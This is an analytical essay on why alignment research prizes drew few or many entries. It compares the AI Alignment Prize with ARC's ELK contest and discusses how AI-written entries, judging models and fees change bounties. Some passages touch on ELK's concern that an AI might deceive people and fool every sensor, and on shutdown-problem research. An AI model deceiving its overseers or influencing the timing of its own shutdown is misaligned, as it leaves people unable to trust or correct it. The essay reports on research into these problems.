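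Polished winning entries could explain a delayed fall if they discouraged capable people from entering, much as the planted translations did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. On Taskcn, people submitting machine translations kept the total number of entries up. Nobody could produce an alignment essay that easily in 2018, so losing the capable entrants would have reduced the total.

Most ELK proposals, by contrast, arrived in the contest's last month. Its early awards may have helped. In the comments below ARC's contest rules, someone who had joined LessWrong about a month earlier said that winning one made them want to try harder.

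### ELK and the last round of the AI Alignment Prize

Paul Christiano funded the AI Alignment Prize, which drew ten entries, and led ARC when it ran the ELK contest, which drew 197. Because he was behind both, a reader might look for the change that explains the difference in entries.

| | AI Alignment Prize, round 4 | ELK |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Second half of 2018, five and a half months | Early 2022, about six weeks |
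| Earlier rounds | Three | None |
| Question | Any new idea about alignment | One problem |
| Examples to follow | Winning posts from earlier rounds | Proposals by ARC, with the counterexamples that defeated them |
| What to send | A link to a public post | A proposal in ARC's template |
| Entries allowed | One per person | Several per person |
| Money promised | $10,000 in total | $5,000 to $50,000 per proposal |
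| Awards | 4 | 56, including honourable mentions |
| Entries that won money | 40% | 28% |

The publicity also differed. Holden Karnofsky, the ARC board member whose proposals were ineligible, wrote an article urging people to try the problem even if they would never work in the field. He described the contest as mainly a way for ARC to find researchers to hire, so entrants could hope for a job as well as a prize.

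ELK paid nearly 14 times as much as the last round and drew about 20 times as many entries. If money alone caused the difference, the elasticity of entries with respect to prize money would be 1.1, compared with 0.2 to 0.6 in other contests. At those lower elasticities, ten entries would have grown to between 17 and 48.

But ELK was new, so it may be better compared with the first round of the AI Alignment Prize than with the fourth. ELK paid 18 times as much as the first round and drew five times as many entries, which gives an elasticity of 0.55, close to the 0.6 for valid translations on Taskcn. Money explains all of ELK's popularity in this comparison, but only a small part in the comparison with the fourth round.

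The model by DiPalantino and Vojnovic, in which each doubling of the prize adds the same number of entrants, doesn't fit these numbers either. For entries to rise from 10 to 197 in just under four doublings, each doubling would have to add about 50, but the AI Alignment Prize gained no entries when it doubled its guaranteed pool.

The two contests differ in at least ten ways, so nobody can say how much each difference contributed. Some should have favoured the smaller contest, which gave people four times as long and paid a larger share of them. ELK's short deadline was an obstacle for some. ARC first said it might close the contest early, and one reader hesitated to start because they could only work on it in pieces over several weeks. According to Jeppesen and Lakhani, winning InnoCentive solutions took an average of 84 days to arrive, twice the length of the ELK contest.

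### How long an alignment entry takes

InnoCentive's entrants spent about 40 hours on a submission. Several people who tried ELK or knew it well gave their own figures in an online discussion.

| Person | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Holden Karnofsky, with almost no formal technical education | 20–30 | Proposals that would have won $15,000 |
| A co-author of ARC's report on the problem | 20, if starting from the finished report | Expected a 50% chance of winning $5,000 |
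| A researcher with a background in alignment and machine learning | About 6 | One proposal, and a counterexample to it |
| A machine learning engineer with seven years' experience | 2 | Two ideas, not yet submitted |
| A software engineer with 15 years' experience | 8 so far, 20 planned | No idea yet |
| An ARC employee's benchmark for a promising technical newcomer | 30 | A decent proposal |

All of these are below InnoCentive's average. They are also far below the 150 hours in the earlier example of a professional who has to learn the subject, so that example overstates the time it takes to enter a contest like ELK. Karnofsky thought the problem required little background because the field was too young to have a large body of research to read.

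Entrants did spend their time differently. On InnoCentive, most people said they already had at least some of the information they needed when they first saw the problem. Karnofsky expected most ELK entrants to spend more than half their time trying to understand the rules. The co-author's estimate was half, the ARC employee's two thirds, and the researcher's about five sixths.

The figures probably understate what a stranger would need. Karnofsky had spent a lot of time discussing AI safety with Christiano, and the co-author had already put about 100 hours into the report. People who gave up after an hour were also less likely to describe their experience. In the comments on the Alignment Research Center's first awards, one entrant said they had spent a lot of time on what seemed to be dead ends, though they had learned some basics of machine learning along the way.

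Even so, the pay was good enough that money alone should have attracted more entrants. The co-author's estimate works out to $125 an hour, and Karnofsky's proposals would have earned $500 to $750 an hour. If the average proposal took 30 hours, ELK paid about $46 an hour, twice the average return on InnoCentive.

The machine learning engineer's account suggests one reason they didn't. The two ideas had come so easily that the engineer assumed they had misunderstood the problem, and they didn't want to waste ARC's time. Someone replied that ARC would almost certainly want to see the ideas. ARC was also worried that good candidates were ruling themselves out because they overestimated how much experience they needed. Even a generous contest can seem not worth entering to people who underestimate their chances.

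The AI Alignment Prize allowed any topic, so entrants could reuse what they already had. Alexander Turner got the central idea for one winning post within an hour of starting to think about the subject, then developed it over several months. He also used the work in an application to a research group and as his final project in a statistics course. Vanessa Kosoy won with an account of her existing research programme, which she said she would probably have written later, or not at all, without the prize. Similarly, Lakhani and colleagues found that 72.5% of InnoCentive winners had built at least partly on existing solutions.

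ELK was quick to learn because there was little past research on it, but that also left entrants less to reuse. A chemist can search a century of published reactions for one that fits, while ELK's entrants had one long report and a few related posts, and ARC had already ruled out the proposals in the report.

### Can outsiders use their own methods?

An outsider can bring a new method to a problem only after recognising that it applies. InnoCentive's staff rewrote each problem so that people in many fields could do this. But ARC used its own terms in its rules, including "direct translator" (a model that reports what it has detected), "human simulator" (a model that reports what a person would believe) and "ontology mismatch" (when the AI and the person divide the world into different basic concepts). The report also drew on Bayes nets, diagrams that show how the probabilities of different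 events depend on one another.

People from other fields did try to connect the problem to what they knew. One reader asked how it differed from a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly intercepts and alters messages between two parties. Others suggested adding a depth sensor or checking how light reflects off the diamond that the AI guards in ARC's example. These are sensible ways to protect a diamond, but ARC wanted a method that worked even if the AI could fool every sensor a person thought of. The example made the problem easier to picture, but it also led some people to apply the wrong expertise. One group that discussed the report was confused by the robber in the example, because the real concern was that the AI might deceive people on its own.

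The 197 proposals also overlapped considerably. ARC could sort about 90% of them into a few families and had already considered most of the approaches. It said it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge. By the earlier calculation, a hundred people with the same approach can be worth less than ten with different ones. Some proposals contained ideas new to ARC, but it did not report whether these came from outsiders.

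The AI Alignment Awards provide better evidence that methods from other fields can work. The shutdown problem is easy to state in ordinary words, and *Winners of AI Alignment Awards Research Contest* shows that several winners approached it through the theory of rational choice. Elliott Thornley examined the assumptions behind his two theorems and proposed giving up one of them, completeness. An agent with incomplete preferences can lack a preference between two options even after one becomes slightly better. He suggested training an agent to lack a preference between being shut down earlier and later, so that it would have no reason to influence the timing.

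Maximilian Snyder won $11,000 for proving that two reasonable-looking conditions conflict. The first requires an agent to choose the more useful of two actions that are equally likely to lead to shutdown. The second requires it to choose an action that is more useful both when shutdown happens and when it doesn't. In a situation with four possible actions, the two conditions together make the agent's preferences circular. Someone who knew decision theory could follow the proof without knowing how AI training works.

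Judges can also do some of the translation. Paul de Font-Reaulx won $5,000 for arguing that an AI could learn to predict what people want because people value some things for the sake of others. One judge, John Wentworth, restated the main point in what he called "standard technical language" and compared it to a Bayes net. He thought the idea was new but that the paper had done little to develop it technically. A judge without the time or background to restate the idea might have missed it.

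In the essay contest, one of the $50,000 first prizes went to three authors who used financial markets to judge how soon advanced AI would arrive. The organisers of the AI Alignment Prize valued clearer explanations of existing work. Mowshowitz and Slepnev gave Kosoy $7,500 partly because her account was much more accessible than earlier writing on the subject.

Stating a problem in general terms does not make it solvable, however, as ARC's matrix questions showed.

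### Four other explanations

Several explanations for low entry have little to do with the contest's design. It is hard to tell them apart using only the number of entries, but they predict different results if a sponsor changes something.

| Explanation | If the prize rose tenfold | What else would increase entries |
|---|---|---|
| Few people are qualified | The same people would enter, plus more weak entrants | Training, after a delay |
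| Qualified people have better-paid work or grants | Established researchers who had stayed away would enter | Paying for time in advance |
| The prize lacks prestige | Few good entrants would join | A more respected sponsor, even without more cash |
| The problems are too hard | More people might try, but nobody would solve them | Paying for partial progress |

The main evidence for a shortage of qualified people comes from the AI Alignment Prize. Three of its 14 winners won more than once in only four rounds, compared with one in eight winners on InnoCentive, even though InnoCentive offered 166 problems. Slepnev concluded that it would be better to pay beginners to study and arrange mentoring for them, but others pointed out that mentors were scarce too. One commenter thought a prize would have to run for more than a year before people learned enough to win it. The AI Alignment Prize closed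 after about 14 months, so it could not test this.

The ELK contest suggests that the shortage depends on the task. ARC paid for 56 proposals, and one of its employees thought a technical newcomer might need only 30 hours to produce a good one. In 2018, few people may have been able to write a winning essay on a topic of their own choosing, but many more could work on a well-explained problem with examples.

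According to the argument about better-paid work, anyone able to win a $5,000 prize could earn more, with less risk, from a job or a grant. One commenter on the AI Alignment Prize suggested that prizes might start to work once there were enough of them for a productive researcher to live on. If so, the number of entries should barely change as prize money increases, then rise sharply when the total approaches a salary. No sponsor has offered enough money for long enough to test this.

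Grants also reach people in other fields. The UK AI Security Institute argues that progress on alignment requires ideas from many disciplines, and its grants pay people to contribute them even if the work fails. But grants don't necessarily reduce the number of prize entries. Most of the AI Alignment Prize's winners already had funding, and they could submit work that someone else had paid for. Competition from grants therefore better explains why few people start new work for a prize than why few people enter one.

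The organisers' preferred explanation was a lack of prestige. *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize*, a short history on LessWrong, lists it as one of two bottlenecks, along with the time the organisers had to spend. Unlike the size of the prize or the number of rivals, it can explain why entries kept falling even as the average payment rose. The organisers' idea that each drop leads to another fits less well, because entries fell from 37 to 12 and then only to 10. Christiano's involvement in both contests also makes it hard to attribute ELK's success to a more respected sponsor, though the chance of a job at ARC may have had a similar effect.

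Finally, the problems may be too hard for a prize of any size. Nobody fully solved either ELK or the matrix questions. But difficulty keeps people from entering only if they can see it beforehand. ARC had warned people that the matrix questions were hard, whereas ELK drew 197 proposals because they were easy to think of, even though they were hard to defend.

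## What happens when AI systems can write the entries?

ARC's ELK contest had received all 197 of its proposals by February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT came out. Today, someone who has spent ten minutes on the rules can have a model write twenty proposals and submit them all. An entry is still worth sending if its expected winnings exceed its cost, but a machine-written one might cost only $1 in time and computing. A one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $5,000 would justify sending it, since that chance is worth $5 on average.

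### The cost of reading

Most of the translations submitted in the 2009 Taskcn experiment also came from software, but they were noticeably bad. A current model's argument about AI alignment reads well whether or not it is right. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 machine-written research proposals with human researchers' work in four areas of computing. In blind reviews by experts, the machine-written proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation and fell furthest behind in how likely they seemed to succeed.

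Suppose a sponsor used to receive 40 entries, half of them worth serious consideration, and now receives 400.

| Contest | Valid entries | Minutes per entry | Hours of reading | Hours per valid entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 entries, written by people | 20 | 30 | 20 | 1 |
| 400 entries, weak ones easy to spot | 20 | 30 if valid, 5 if not | 42 | 2.1 |
| 400 entries, weak ones hard to spot | 20 | 30 | 200 | 10 |
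| 400 entries, AI also writes good ones | 200 | 30 | 200 | 1 |

At $50 an hour, 200 hours of reading would cost twice as much as a $5,000 prize, even if half the entries are good.

A sponsor who can't afford to read every entry may read only some, which gives careful solvers a reason to leave. In a contest like ELK, which paid for each acceptable proposal, a solver with a one-in-ten chance of $5,000 can expect $500. If the sponsor reads 100 of the 400 entries at random, the expected winnings fall to $125, and a solver whose entry takes $400 worth of time stays out. The machine-written entry's expected winnings fall from $5 to $1.25, which still covers its cost.

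### Bug reports and conference papers

The developers of curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, used to pay a bounty for reports of security flaws. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, writes in *High-Quality Chaos* (2026) that junk reports became so frequent during 2025 and early 2026 that curl shut the bounty down on February 1.

He had tried milder measures first, according to LWN, a news site about free software. He added a form that asked reporters whether they had used AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open new accounts the next day. Public shaming helped a little.

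Then the reports improved. In March, curl resumed taking them through HackerOne, without a bounty, and by April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Almost all showed signs of AI use, but 15–16% identified a real vulnerability, at least as large a share as in 2024, and many others pointed to ordinary bugs. People from more than 25 other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told Stenberg they had seen the same trend, so better AI models are a more likely cause of the improvement than the end of curl's bounty. Curl's developers still have to read six or seven reports for each real vulnerability, and Stenberg expects the volume to overload maintainers further.

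Academic conferences have a similar problem, with publication as the reward instead of cash. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, drew about 800 submissions in each of the last two years, but its public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November 2026. The STOC 2027 programme committee explained its new policies by saying that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and show the authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work. The total doubled despite these rules, although it might have been higher without them.

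Some of the extra papers may be good. Feige (2026) writes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI is more and more often doing almost all of the work behind papers comparable in quality to those at the major theory conferences.

Conceptual alignment entries are more like position papers, which argue for a view instead of proving a theorem. NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, used a commercial AI-text detector on the submissions to its 2026 position paper track. It decided to reject 178 of them (18.4%) without review and to request evidence that people had contributed substantially to another 123. Together these are nearly a third of the track's submissions.

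### AI systems as the missing solvers

Cheaper entries could help a bounty that nobody enters. The professional in the earlier example needed 150 hours, worth $7,500, to try for a $5,000 prize that the sponsor had an even chance of paying. If a model explained the background and drafted the proof, and she spent ten hours directing and checking it and $100 on computing, her entry would cost $600. The expected payout of $2,500 would then cover the costs of four people like her instead of none.

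AI systems have already solved harder problems than most bounties pose. In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. Erdős had offered $500 for a solution. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million. The solution is a computer-checked proof that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 agent-hours. A $5,000 prize would have paid about half a cent per agent-hour, and the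 full $1 million would have paid $1.14. AI has made plausible entries nearly free to produce, but a correct answer to a very hard question can still cost far more than a small prize.

The same proof led to a dispute over credit. *anaguma's Shortform*, a thread on LessWrong, recounts that the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had worked on the problem for a year with help from Claude and OpenAI's Codex, and had released computer-checked proofs of related results. Buckmaster was concerned that OpenAI might have trained its model on their Codex sessions. OpenAI denies having seen their work and says his recent prompts could not have influenced the model. In a prize contest, the sponsor would have to settle such a dispute. Solvers who worry about this may keep their drafts out of AI tools, even though the tools make entering less work.

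Small bounties have also attracted useful AI-assisted work. According to an article quoted in *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Stenberg knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections by the time curl's bounty was closing. Many may have concerned ordinary bugs, so the count doesn't show how many reports earned a payment.

If an AI model available through an ordinary subscription can solve a problem, the sponsor can run the model and skip the contest. A bounty is still useful when outsiders have a stronger model, or an idea the sponsor wouldn't have thought to try.

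### Can a machine screen the entries?

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can pick the better of two proposals for AI safety experiments. An AI model wrote all the proposals, so the task is close to the one a sponsor now faces. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals in which a strongly confident researcher scored one at least two points above the other.

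Scores from other researchers favoured the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, slightly better than guessing, and the other models were close to chance. In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models and reported the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*. Two other new models scored near chance. The rerun shows no sign of progress, but with only 92 pairs, luck can move a score by ten points, so the results don't establish that newer models are worse.

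Entries to a bounty all address the same question, and models seem to be worse at comparing proposals of that kind. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. If its overall accuracy of 60% comes from the same runs, it was right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals answered the same question. Baig and colleagues found that models gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question they were shown. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy on those 18 pairs rose by 17 percentage points. An entrant who knew this could gain an advantage with an AI judge by repeating the sponsor's wording.

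People were not reliable judges either. Before the discussions, researchers agreed with one another on 53% of pairs, counting judgments at every level of confidence. They had about six minutes to read and score each proposal, and the discussion added four more. The 77% applies only to the clear cases left after filtering, whereas a sponsor has to judge every entry.

A model might still be useful for screening out the worst entries. *SoundnessBench* (2026) gave models research proposals that experts had judged sound or unsound. Under ordinary instructions, LLaMA-3.3-70B, an older open model, caught 5.4% of the unsound ones. Under harsher instructions it caught 55.6%, but it also rejected about a quarter of the sound ones. If 20 of 400 entries were valid, the harsher instructions would leave the sponsor about 184 to read, which would cut reading time from 200 hours to 92 but lose five of the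 valid entries.

Entrants can use a model to check their own work. For its 2026 conference, STOC offered authors an optional review from a tool based on Google's Gemini that looked for gaps in mathematical rigour. The authors and the scheme's organisers saw the reviews, but the committee that chose the papers did not. A bounty sponsor could offer a similar review before the deadline, without paying an expert to read drafts.

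### Fees, deposits, limits and formal proofs

A $10 entry fee would make the $5 machine-written entry unprofitable on average and would hardly matter to someone with a one-in-ten chance of $5,000. But it could put off people who underrate their own work, such as the engineer who hesitated to send ARC two ideas.

A refundable deposit is easier on serious entrants than a fee. Suppose the sponsor takes $50 and returns it for any serious attempt, whether or not it wins. If the sponsor wrongly keeps one in ten deposits from serious entrants, they lose $5 each on average. If it keeps 95% of the deposits on junk, each junk entry costs its submitter an average of $47.50. This works only if the judges can tell serious entries from junk, and the researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed about which of two proposals was better. The sponsor also profits whenever it refuses a refund, so entrants might trust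 the scheme more if someone else held the money. None of the measures LWN lists for curl involved charging people to submit, so the case for fees and deposits rests on this kind of arithmetic.

Conferences have chosen limits instead. For 2027, ICLR, another machine learning conference, allows 20 papers per author, but only one from people who have never published at a major conference in the field. A limit works only if people can't return under another name, as banned curl reporters could. A strict limit for newcomers also restricts the outsiders whom broadcast search is meant to reach, although they need only one good entry. If sponsors pay for every acceptable proposal, entrants can also split one idea into several. For 2027, EACL, a conference on language technology, doesn't allow an author's papers to overlap in their stated contributions.

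Using an AI-text detector, as NeurIPS did, makes less sense for most bounties. A correct proof is just as useful if a machine wrote it, and a detector would reject it while letting through a bad argument by a person. Detection is more reasonable when the sponsor is also looking for people to hire, as ARC was.

For mathematics, the most promising remedy is to require a formal proof in a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check every step. The sponsor can then reject 399 faulty proofs without reading any of them. Someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question, but only once, before the contest opens. ARC's matrix questions could probably be formalized with some effort, since they ask for a method with a proven running time. This wouldn't work for ELK because nobody has a formal definition of an honest answer.

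### Which findings about people still hold

The formula n = sV/c still explains why people enter, but its estimate of how many will enter is no longer useful. With an entry cost of $1, a $5,000 bounty with an even chance of payment would support 2,500 entries. Changing the prize probably won't control the number of entries. Invalid translations on Taskcn varied only weakly with the reward, and curl received more reports after it stopped paying.

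Varied entrants should matter more than before, because people who ask the same few models will often get the same answer. Stenberg has noticed very detailed duplicates among curl's reports. Telling a model to be original may not help much, since the machine-written proposals in *IdeaTaste* whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst with the experts.

Reputation may become a weaker reason to enter, because a good entry no longer shows that the entrant understands it. Lance Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026) describes a group of theory faculty who want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, in addition to any earlier ones. The group also wants committees to test how well the candidate understands these works.

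The finding most at risk is that unsuitable people screen themselves out. On InnoCentive, entering took work, so people had a good reason to stay away unless they thought they had something to offer, and the firms never had to read entries from the rest. When people can use AI to write an entry in ten minutes, the sponsor has to do that screening.
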